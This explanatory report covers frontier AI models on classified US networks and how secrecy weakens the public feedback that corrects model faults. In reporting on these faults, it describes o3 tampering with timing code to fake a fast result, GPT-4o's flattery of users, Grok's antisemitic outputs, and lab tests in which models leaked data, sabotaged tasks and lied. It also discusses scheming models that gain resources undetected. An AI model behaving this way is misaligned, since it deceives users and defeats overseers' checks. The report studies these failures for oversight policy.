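# Frontier AI models in classified and government-only use: deployment without public feedback

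## Frontier models on classified networks, and how public use corrects a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most people know them through public products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Since 2024 their developers have also supplied them to American defence and intelligence agencies. Some copies run on classified networks, which are government computer networks for secret information, separate from the internet and open only to people with a security clearance. Some are government versions, which the developer has trained, tuned or configured for official customers.

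When a model is public, customers complain about it, journalists report the complaints, academics test it, and the developer reads its own logs. Hardly any of these people can access a model on a classified network. How much that matters depends on what they contribute when they have access and on what agencies put in their place.

Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

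### How a model reaches a classified network

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A developer can therefore hand over a copy without connecting the classified network to its own servers. Usually, a cloud firm or contractor installs the copy on machines the government already trusts with classified data. After the agency's security officials test and approve the installation, cleared staff start using the model, often inside another program rather than in a chat window.

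AI companies work through cloud firms and contractors because security approval is slow and those firms already have it. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*, AI companies have partnered with cloud providers that had passed FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced that they would offer Claude to the government through Amazon's cloud. Under that arrangement, an analyst who noticed something odd in Claude's output would have been using Palantir's software on Amazon's machines, under an agency's security rules, several steps removed from the Anthropic engineers who could retrain the model.

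The Pentagon assigns cloud systems an Impact Level based on how sensitive their data may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers secret data. Officials also use the semi-official label "level 7" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Approval at one level does not extend to higher levels, so a model cleared only for level 5 may not process secret documents.

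GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its whole workforce, operates at level 5. It is closed to the public but not classified, and people use it largely for paperwork. The military's edition of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). On the classified side, by contrast, the military used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, according to BBC reporting relayed by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

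The two settings also differ in what users can tell outsiders. People on GenAI.mil can compare it with the public products they use at home. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's statement that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on the portal, although the Pentagon had announced in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them there. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agents". A reporter could publish the official's complaints, but an analyst whose complaint concerns a model's reading of a secret document cannot describe that document to a reporter or to most of the developer's staff.

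### From 2024 to the end of 2026

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed a model built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies, in a cloud with no internet connection. Microsoft kept the model static so that it could read the agencies' files without learning from them. The Palantir agreement followed in November. People in the field usually credit Anthropic with being first onto classified systems, as Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, did in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Whether Anthropic was first depends on how one counts Microsoft's installation.

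Agencies began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's government versions of Claude, in March 2025. The public learned of it in June from Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), when agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had the models. In July, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security missions. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify which missions.

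GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join it, and by June expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, together with Grok, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Even though the service is unclassified, ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to use, while AI companies replace their best models several times a year.

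Reported user numbers for GenAI.mil differ somewhat. The department counted 1.3 million users of the portal by 1 May 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million by the start of July. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, also gave 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million, at a conference on 22 September 2026, and said about half a million people used the portal nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). He said that when the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly on models that its own laboratories had put together. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The likeliest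 explanation is that Mazol was repeating July's count and that ChatGPT and Grok had since attracted more users, though the 2 million may also count something other than people. The "3 million" in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is the number of people with access.

The Pentagon has published no comparable count for frontier models on classified networks. The closest figure is for Maven, the military's main system for intelligence data, which Palantir builds and which analysts used to reach Claude. Harper reported from the same conference that more than 100,000 people use Maven, but Maven does much more than run language models. Mazol said the department would go on to deploy frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks and in special access programmes, whose existence the government sometimes does not admit.

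On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, the first supplier (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The order allowed six months for the removal. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The case was still in the courts in October (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

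Replacements came on 1 May, when the Pentagon announced agreements to bring the technology of eight companies onto level 6 and level 7 networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Amazon and Oracle were included mainly because they own data centres. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had also wanted open-source models, which an agency can download and run without the developer handing them over. It is hard to tell how much the agreements changed in practice that spring. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the department gave no date on which any of the models would be available. Breaking Defense also relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. Mythos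 was not yet available to the public, so it had no public track record.

Removing Claude took longer than the order allowed. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and all of the Maven work had done so "months ago". Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed to the BBC in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. But according to 吳, several of the BBC's sources said Claude had remained in use for intelligence work until that month,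 including in operations against Iran.

Michael and those sources may both be right, if the late use ran through some system other than Maven, but outsiders cannot find out whether it did. This leaves the public with two accounts of a fact as basic as which company's model helped to sort military intelligence in September 2026. No later announcement had resolved this by early December 2026.

### What public feedback consists of

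In the rest of this report, "public feedback" means what a developer and society learn about a model because people outside the developer and the customer can use it, study it and report on it. It comes from users, journalists, academic testers, courts, competitors and the developer's own usage data.

Users matter mainly because they are numerous and varied. Each one notices few problems and reports only some of them. But a few hundred million people will together try nearly everything, including things no test team thought of, and a single user's screenshot can start a public argument about what the model did.

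Journalists collect such cases, and they also seek documents. The Intercept went to court to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Journalists can therefore still get some information about models on classified networks, but the records obtained here were contracts, which don't record the errors a model makes in use.

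Academic testers ask a model the same question a thousand times with small changes, which a user doesn't have the patience to do. They count the answers and publish the method so that others can repeat it. This requires access to the model itself or a very similar one.

Courts can force a company to disclose evidence it would rather keep private. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a complaint that quoted at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. A lawsuit like this needs a plaintiff who knows that a model was involved and has the record of what it produced.

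Competitors have a commercial reason to find faults in each other's models, and developers have a reason to fix their own because customers can leave. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of tests that each had run on the other's public models. Some of this competitive feedback remains inside the Pentagon because it now has several suppliers. Kahn told DefenseScoop that access to several models lets users compare accuracy and speed directly and learn that the systems differ. Michael reported that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. His account deserves somewhat less weight because he was a party to the dispute with Anthropic, and because speed and likeability are the easiest qualities to compare.

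Usage data includes conversation logs, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alarms from safety filters (separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs), and results from trials that give two groups of users different versions of a model. It is the least public of these channels, since only the developer sees it, but it exists only where the public uses the model. It can also mislead, as it did in the spring of 2025.

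### The five steps of correction

A failure leads to a better model only if somebody notices it, reports it to someone who can act, diagnoses the cause and repairs it, and other people then check the repair. A correction can stall at any of these five steps. One well-documented case went through all of them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within two days users had noticed that it flattered them absurdly. They posted examples in which it praised ridiculous business plans and applauded a user's decision to stop taking medication. These posts spread on X and Reddit and served as reports of the problem, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged on 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

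OpenAI published its full diagnosis on 2 May, after the repair, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users rate agreement well because they like it. OpenAI said the new signal had probably weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer the new version. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and trial results.

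Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then checked the repair by running a few hundred tests on ChatGPT in May, and published the results. In some tests the model still tended to agree with the user, and in others it now disagreed excessively. The flattery that had caused the outcry was gone, but OpenAI had less control over how much the model agreed with users than a clean rollback suggested.

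People whom OpenAI did not employ and could not overrule noticed the fault, reported it and did the checking. Only OpenAI could diagnose and repair it, because nobody else had the training records or could change the model. An agency that runs a model on a closed network has to find people among its own staff to do what the outsiders did, or go without. Insiders can correctly notice a fault and still change nothing, as happened with OpenAI's expert testers.

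The case also flatters public feedback somewhat, because the fault was so easy to see.

### Three kinds of failure

An obvious error is one that any reader of the output can recognise. In July 2025, after an update, Grok produced a string of racist and antisemitic comments on X and in one instance referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Nobody needed a test to tell that something had gone wrong. (The public alarm had a limited effect on the customer. xAI's contract with the Pentagon came about a week later, as Albon observed at the time.)

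Closed networks probably handle errors of this kind well enough, at least when the errors get in a user's way. Claude Gov is some evidence for this. Ordinary Claude models tended to refuse requests that involved classified material, a problem that an analyst with a clearance would notice at once. Anthropic used direct feedback from its government customers, with no public involvement, to build versions that refuse less. The only missing step is a check by others, because only those customers can use the new versions.

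A model with no hidden purpose can still make errors that are hard to notice. Its summary may leave out the one paragraph that mattered, or its translation from an uncommon dialect may reverse a speaker's meaning, and the text still reads well. Exposing such an error takes someone who knows the right answer independently and has a reason to look. Many people in public life are in that position. Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs with court decisions that a chatbot invented, and opposing counsel and judges have caught them because it is their job to look the decisions up. An intelligence analyst, however, often uses a model because nobody has time to read the originals, and the event that would prove a summary wrong may come years later or not at all.

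Habit makes this worse. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's next step had to be training its users against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine. One official, by contrast, told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. By the Pentagon's count, GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If one answer in a thousand contained a plausible mistake that its reader missed (an invented rate, for scale only), there would be tens of thousands of mistakes in unclassified paperwork alone.

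Misaligned conduct is even harder to detect, because the result looks like good work. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or follows rules other than those its developer and users intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example in June 2025. It had asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and the model tampered with the code that measured the running time so that the program would appear fast. The score was excellent, and METR's researchers found the tampering because they examined what the model had done as well as its score.

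Ordinary users are not much help against this, because a model that has learned to please whoever grades it will tend to please them too, and satisfied users don't complain. Detection takes people who can read step-by-step records of the model's work, run the same task many times under different conditions, and compare the model's behavior when its input suggests that someone is watching with its behavior otherwise. Outside researchers can do a fair amount of that with a public model, but only the agency, its contractors and the developer's cleared staff can try it with a model on a classified network.

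## The view that military secrecy removes the corrections gradual adoption relies on

One well-known case for optimism about AI depends on people seeing its failures in time to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will be very large but will take decades to arrive, which gives institutions time to learn from failures as they appear.

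Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, has since argued that armed forces lack the checks they count on. Ashley Deeks, drawing on the law of government secrecy, and Heidy Khlaaf, drawing on safety engineering, have raised similar concerns.

### Where gradual adoption needs feedback

Some causes of slow adoption don't depend on feedback. A firm that buys an AI tool still has to retrain staff and reorganise their work, which takes years even if the tool never fails.

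Others depend heavily on feedback. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals can catch such a fault because they soon learn which patients really have sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiences like this to keep AI out of high-stakes work until it has proved reliable enough. Self-driving cars went through a slower version of this process. Better cars could drive on more realistic roads, which produced better data for improving the cars further. This took more than two decades because nobody could safely skip stages.

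Their answer to misalignment also relies on people noticing failures. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A robot that takes "get paperclips as quickly as possible" too literally will break traffic laws or steal, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

Market pressure also depends on being able to trace harm to a product. Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because regulators revoked its licence, and safety failures helped to end Uber's self-driving business. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms caused and companies have felt much less pressure. A faulty intelligence summary is probably closer to the social media case, since it may be impossible to tell afterwards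 what difference the summary made.

The essay also mentions two obstacles to learning that get much worse on a classified network. Organisations dislike sharing sensitive data with AI companies, so each may have to learn its lessons separately. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it misses failures that reporters never hear about.

Part of the argument would still hold without public feedback. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say that a reader can accept either one alone. The safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without perfecting its aims, by limiting what a system can reach, monitoring and auditing it, and using automatic cut-offs. An agency can do all of this on a closed network. Losing public feedback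 would most weaken the parts about accidents and about systems proving themselves in stages.

### The military exception

In their discussion of arms races, Narayanan and Kapoor "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis".

They repeat it a few paragraphs later, where the context helps explain why they need it. They doubt that countries will race to adopt unsafe civilian AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. They compare this to nuclear power. Its dangers were local, so it met a strong public backlash and never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. They add that the comparison does not cover military AI. A military system's mistakes may well kill people in another country, whose voters have no say over the government that used it.

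Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have published the deeper analysis. The list of their most important essays in *At a glance*, which runs to August 2026, has no title on military use, though it is a selection and a shorter piece could exist. The closest is a passing remark in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they wrote in May 2026. They cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI companies. That remark concerns what governments may do to developers and does not address how anyone would find out that a military model was performing badly.

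### Rivalry, cost and secrecy

In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), whose views the military academy does not endorse, argues that three features make armed forces an exception: rivalry rewards early adoption, other people suffer the consequences of errors, and secrecy hides performance. Each disrupts a different part of the process by which a failure leads to a better model.

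Rivalry weakens correction mostly by delaying repairs. A hospital has good reasons to wait before adopting an unproven tool, because doctors who rely on it can face liability if a patient is harmed. A commander who waits may face an enemy who has already adopted the tool, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts at risk the funding of exercises that make too little use of AI. Staff can still notice a model's bad answers and complain about them, but the repair may mean doing without the model for some weeks, and everyone above them has a reason to put that off. The removal of Claude, which took about seven months, suggests that withdrawal can be slow even when the order comes from the top.

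Who is harmed by an error matters mainly because it affects whether the error is reported. In civilian life, people injured by a product often report the fault themselves, by complaining or suing. Sullivan points out that when a military project fails, taxpayers lose the money, and when a military system picks the wrong target, civilians on the battlefield lose their lives. Neither group can report these failures to the developer.

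His main example is Israel's use in Gaza of two AI systems, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and the Gospel, which marks buildings. Sullivan writes that with such tools the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. He argues that this could greatly increase civilian deaths even if every target were lawful. Under the law of war, the expected civilian harm from a strike must not be out of proportion to its military value, but each strike is judged separately, so nobody has to add up the harm across strikes. This is a strong point about law, but it isn't really about failed correction, because in the case he describes the software works as its owners intend and there is no error to report.

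Secrecy makes errors harder to notice and weakens the final check by others. Sullivan's examples of people who provide that check include judges who catch invented citations and job applicants who can sue when a hiring tool discriminates. In the military, classification keeps the data from independent researchers, and the state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a court.

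Some of the problems he attributes to secrecy come from war itself. He cites military researchers' finding that misidentification caused about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012, with confirmation bias as a recurring problem. An army that published everything would still often not know who had been in a building. The finding also somewhat weakens his argument, since someone with access to the records did eventually count the errors.

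### Two black boxes

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about democratic accountability. She treats AI that can kill people or lead to their detention as the highest risk, but the book also covers intelligence analysis.

In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's podcast *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks explained the title. The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner one is the AI model, whose own designers struggle to say how it reached a conclusion. She argues that these two old problems get worse in combination.

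People who can't see how a model works inside can still test it from outside, and when an agency works in secret, a congressional committee with clearances can call in the responsible official and ask for reasons. Both methods work less well when a secret agency uses such a model. Outside testers can't reach the model, and the official who appears before the committee may not know why the software flagged one man and ignored another.

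A model can supply an explanation when asked, but Deeks warns that the explanation may be made up. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, objected that people invent reasons too. She replied that Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary and compare the answers, which might be harder with a machine. That reply seems weak for language models, because anyone with access can question a model ten thousand times in an afternoon, far more than Congress could question a secretary. The difficulty is getting access, which Deeks partly concedes when she says that most of her concerns would remain even if researchers learned to interpret models much better. Her argument rests mainly on the outer box, government secrecy.

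Classified information is also restricted among people who hold clearances. Deeks told Rozenshtein that a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets will not see information about a counter-terrorism operation. If several offices share a model, one team could discover a serious fault and another might keep relying on the model, because that team isn't allowed to read the documents containing the evidence.

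*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) applies the argument to Congress, whose members may not know whether intelligence officials used AI to produce an important report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks would require agencies to report risky uses of AI, roughly as they now report covert operations. Patel, who directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, doubts that such rules would suit AI, because a covert operation is an identifiable event, while an AI system may run continuously in the background, and someone would first have to decide which of its many outputs are incidents.

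### Safety for a particular use

Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that a system can only be safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type. Defence engineers likewise check whether a system meets its safety requirements and whether it does its job where people will use it. AI companies instead report scores on general tests and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Khlaaf and West argue that a military buyer can't tell from either whether a model is fit to help select targets.

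They give Safety Integrity Levels as an example of a proper threshold. These levels limit how often a system may fail when someone needs it. At the lowest level it may fail in 1% to 10% of cases, and at the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%.

To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below a given figure, a tester needs a run of trials without a failure, and the number of trials must be roughly three divided by that figure. Showing a rate below 10% takes about 30 trials, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Every trial has to resemble real use, and somebody has to know the right answer. If the task is to summarise intercepted conversations, people must read all 30,000 originals. A few hundred satisfied analysts are too few to provide this evidence, and a few hundred million satisfied members of the public can't provide it either, because they used the models for different tasks.

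After the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the companies' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military support. Some experimental contracts need no formal testing. According to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she thought these contracts did, because the department had said it wanted the models for critical national security challenges. She also considers commercial models more dangerous than purpose-built military ones, partly because, as she and West write in their paper, a model trained for general tasks has many more ways to fail.

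Khlaaf's main argument partly undercuts Sullivan's, though the two often appear on the same side. If safety depends on the particular use, then years of public experience with ChatGPT reveal little about how well it sorts intelligence, and the military loses less by going without that experience. Khlaaf and West do complain that corporate secrecy and military classification together shut out independent scrutiny, but Khlaaf wants rigorous testing for each use, which cleared testers could do in secret.

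*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes something like this, with defence and intelligence agencies using their existing test programmes. It prioritises testing for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. Khlaaf and West, writing in April 2025, regard worries about a model's own intent as speculative. That view became harder to defend two months later, when METR published its account of o3 tampering with the timer.

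### Feedback that reaches the developer but not the public

Sullivan writes that the mechanisms of feedback are "weakened, redirected, or inverted" in military settings, but he doesn't say that they are gone. In one of his examples, feedback arrives faster than it would in peacetime. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, invites foreign arms companies to try their products at the front. The companies receive real-time performance data from combat and almost immediate comments from soldiers and engineers. Sullivan includes the scheme because Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences when a product fails, but it is still a very effective way for manufacturers to learn that a product doesn't work.

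The reduced refusals in Claude Gov are a milder case of the same thing. So the claim that secrecy removes feedback is too strong. But the feedback that gets through is mostly about faults the customer notices and wants fixed. An operator can easily see that a drone has missed its target, whereas an analyst may pass on a bad translation without suspecting it. A customer also has little reason to report a fault that only hurts someone else.

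Public pushback has also sometimes led an agency to change its plans, and Patel notes that Deeks describes two such cases. But critics can object to a plan once they hear that it exists, whereas they would need to see the output to criticise an error.

### Targeting systems and general-purpose models

Most of Sullivan's evidence about harm concerns targeting systems and weapons, so it doesn't apply directly to an officer who uses ChatGPT to fill in a travel form. If the form is wrong, the officer has to redo it and is also the person best placed to complain. Intelligence analysis falls somewhere between these two cases.

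However, the line between the two kinds of system has become less clear. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran as part of a larger system. The Pentagon had used machine vision, software that recognises objects in images, for such work since 2021.

General-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT have public versions, and a fault that someone finds in one may also be present in the classified copy. This is one advantage over Lavender, which has no public version, so nobody outside the Israeli military can test anything like it.

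Error rates are harder to measure for language models than for Lavender, however. Lavender has one job, so its owners could in principle investigate a sample of the people it marked and work out an error rate. A language model on a classified network may translate in one office, write code in another and summarise drone footage in a third. Each office sees only a small number of its errors, and the error rate for one task is a poor guide to the rate for another. Khlaaf's demand for testing by use is therefore hardest to meet for general-purpose models.

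### How many users make adoption broad

The argument about gradual adoption also requires a way to tell whether adoption is still gradual. GenAI.mil reached more than half of the Pentagon's workforce within about seven months. On its face, this is the rapid spread that Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect.

They would want to know more before agreeing. They write in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion", and that diffusion depends on how many people use a tool, for how long, and for what. They cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. That figure included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. GenAI.mil also handles a great deal of routine clerical work, so its user count is weak evidence that the military has quickly adopted AI for consequential work.

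The order of events is harder to reconcile with gradual adoption. If systems are proven in less critical settings first, the Pentagon should have started with paperwork and then moved on to secret intelligence. But intelligence agencies had a version of GPT-4, and then Claude Gov, well before GenAI.mil opened. The public had already used earlier versions for everyday tasks, and the first classified uses may have been fairly routine. Still, government staff did not get a long trial on low-stakes work before the models reached classified use.

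The number of users can also be a poor measure of how much a system does. Israel would not need many operators to keep up 100 targets a day for a year, which would be about 730 times the old rate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 essay that a criminal attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They don't extend this point to armies, but a small targeting cell with a fast enough system is in much the same position.

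No particular number of users makes adoption broad, because adding users has two opposite effects. It usually increases both the number of decisions a faulty model can spoil and the number of people who might notice the fault. Public products have many of both. A classified system can influence many decisions while only a few people see its output, which is the worst combination for correcting faults. The Pentagon's plan to extend frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks would add people who could notice a fault, but many of them would work in separate compartments and could not tell each other what they had seen.

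## The view that classified use resembles use inside the developer

Sullivan, Deeks and Khlaaf base their arguments on how armies and governments behave. Other researchers have come to similar concerns by studying AI companies, whose staff often use a new model long before the public can. OpenAI's employees, for instance, had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. A model may already be doing important work then, and its developer alone decides what to tell outsiders about it. A model on a classified network also does important work out of public view. Much of the case against unexamined internal use therefore applies to classified use, although on a classified network the developer may also be unable to see what is happening.

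### Why internal use worries researchers

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. They expect developers to keep their best models internal for longer and longer, and some models might never be released. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer if used internally than if sold, and rivals learn less about a model they can't use.

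The model used inside the company may also be riskier than the one the public later gets. Refusals and safety filters exist largely to stop outsiders from misusing a model, and they can make it less useful, so staff sometimes work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request. The internal model may also have access to the company's code and computing clusters. Without a public release to prepare for, the company may not test the model before staff use it, so they may discover a dangerous ability only in the course of their work. Stix and colleagues worry most about two scenarios. In one, a scheming model helps build its successors and gains resources undetected. In the other, a company uses its internal models to quietly accumulate enough power to threaten democratic government.

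They admit that much of this is speculative, and say in a footnote that companies had published too little to show whether internal models got less scrutiny. So the paper established only that outsiders couldn't rule out careless internal use, not that it happened.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal use with release to outside customers. Regulators can learn about a released model from public feedback, regardless of what the company discloses. An internal model produces no such feedback, so even a regulator with the power to demand documents may not know the model exists. In nuclear power, by contrast, American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

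Kwon and Casper also raise the problem that assessments of internal models can quickly go out of date. Public products come in versions, because customers want them to behave the same from one week to the next, but staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. A system assessed in January may be rather different by March. This may well be less of a problem on a classified network. Microsoft kept its early GPT-4 installation static, and an agency that has to approve each new copy will not receive one every day. However, less frequent updates also mean that a known fault can stay in place for a long time.

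### What the label "external" misses

Stix and colleagues base their definition on the International AI Safety Report, which separates internal use from external deployment "either publicly or to private customers". An intelligence agency is a private customer, so classified use counts as external deployment under this definition, as does a chatbot sold to a bank for its website.

The label "external" is right about ownership, which matters because a separate organisation pays for the model and can take its money elsewhere. But in both papers "external" also suggests "visible", and the agency's use is much less visible than the bank's. The bank's chatbot will annoy some customers, who can post about it publicly, but the agency's analysts can't do the same with the model they use.

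The label "external deployment" also doesn't distinguish a standard product from a special one. Claude Gov formally counts as externally deployed, but outside researchers can't test it because, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, only people in classified environments can use it.

A more important difference is that classified use separates the people who hold the records of a failure from the people who can retrain the model. Inside a developer, both groups work for the same company. On a classified network, the agency holds the records but the developer has the means to fix the model, and how much the developer can see depends on the contract and the installation. Classified use is worse than internal use in this respect, so comparing the two may understate the problem.

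### Who has extended the worry to classified networks

Stix and colleagues write in a footnote that AI companies might one day merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and that many of the same concerns would remain. They don't pursue the possibility further. Elsewhere they treat government mainly as an outside party, and recommend that developers share safety information about internal models with the relevant agencies. That is less reassuring when the agencies are also customers who want to use the models quickly.

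Two members of the group went further a year later. In the memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that an agency should treat a model on a secret network much as it treats an employee with a clearance. By the government's definition, an insider has authorised access and could use it to do damage, deliberately or by mistake. A model on a level 6 or level 7 network has that access. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and lied about what they did, although Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not necessarily predict behaviour in real use. Most rules on insider risk refer to "a person", so the programmes that vet and monitor cleared staff may not cover AI models.

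The memo recommends testing under the conditions of each use, continuous monitoring, and controls that would hold even if a model got past both. An essay in Lawfare starts from a similar point and considers whether counterintelligence, which has always dealt with human spies, could help institutions decide when to trust an AI system they can't easily see into.

*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, gives reasons to expect more misalignment in classified use than in civilian use. It describes an experiment in which an AI agent learned to run obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. War often presents situations that training did not cover, partly because enemies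 practise deception. The paper adds that intelligence work calls for secrecy and sometimes for deceit, whereas developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The claim that classified use repeats the conditions of internal use is an inference from comparing the papers about companies with the papers about agencies. None of these works argues this. The inference is reasonable where the two settings share a feature, such as the absence of outside testers, and weak where they differ.

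### Public, internal and classified use side by side

| | Public use | Internal use | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Anyone with an account | The developer's staff, and other AI systems they run | Cleared officials and contractors |
| Which version | The released one, with refusals and safety filters | Often an unreleased one, sometimes without refusals | A copy of a commercial model, or a government version that refuses less |
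| What it can act on | Whatever the user connects to it | The developer's code, computing clusters and training runs | Secret files and, in some cases, systems that help select targets |
| Who sees the records | The user and the developer | The developer | The agency and its cleared contractors; the developer only as far as the arrangement allows |
| Who can retrain it | The developer | The developer, as often as it likes | The developer, but the agency must then approve and install the new copy |
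| Who may publish a failure | Anyone | The developer, and outside evaluators within agreed limits | The agency; others generally need its permission |
| Which disclosure laws apply | California and New York require a public report at release, and reports of serious incidents | The same two states require confidential quarterly summaries, and reports of serious incidents | On paper the same as for public use, with exemptions for national security |

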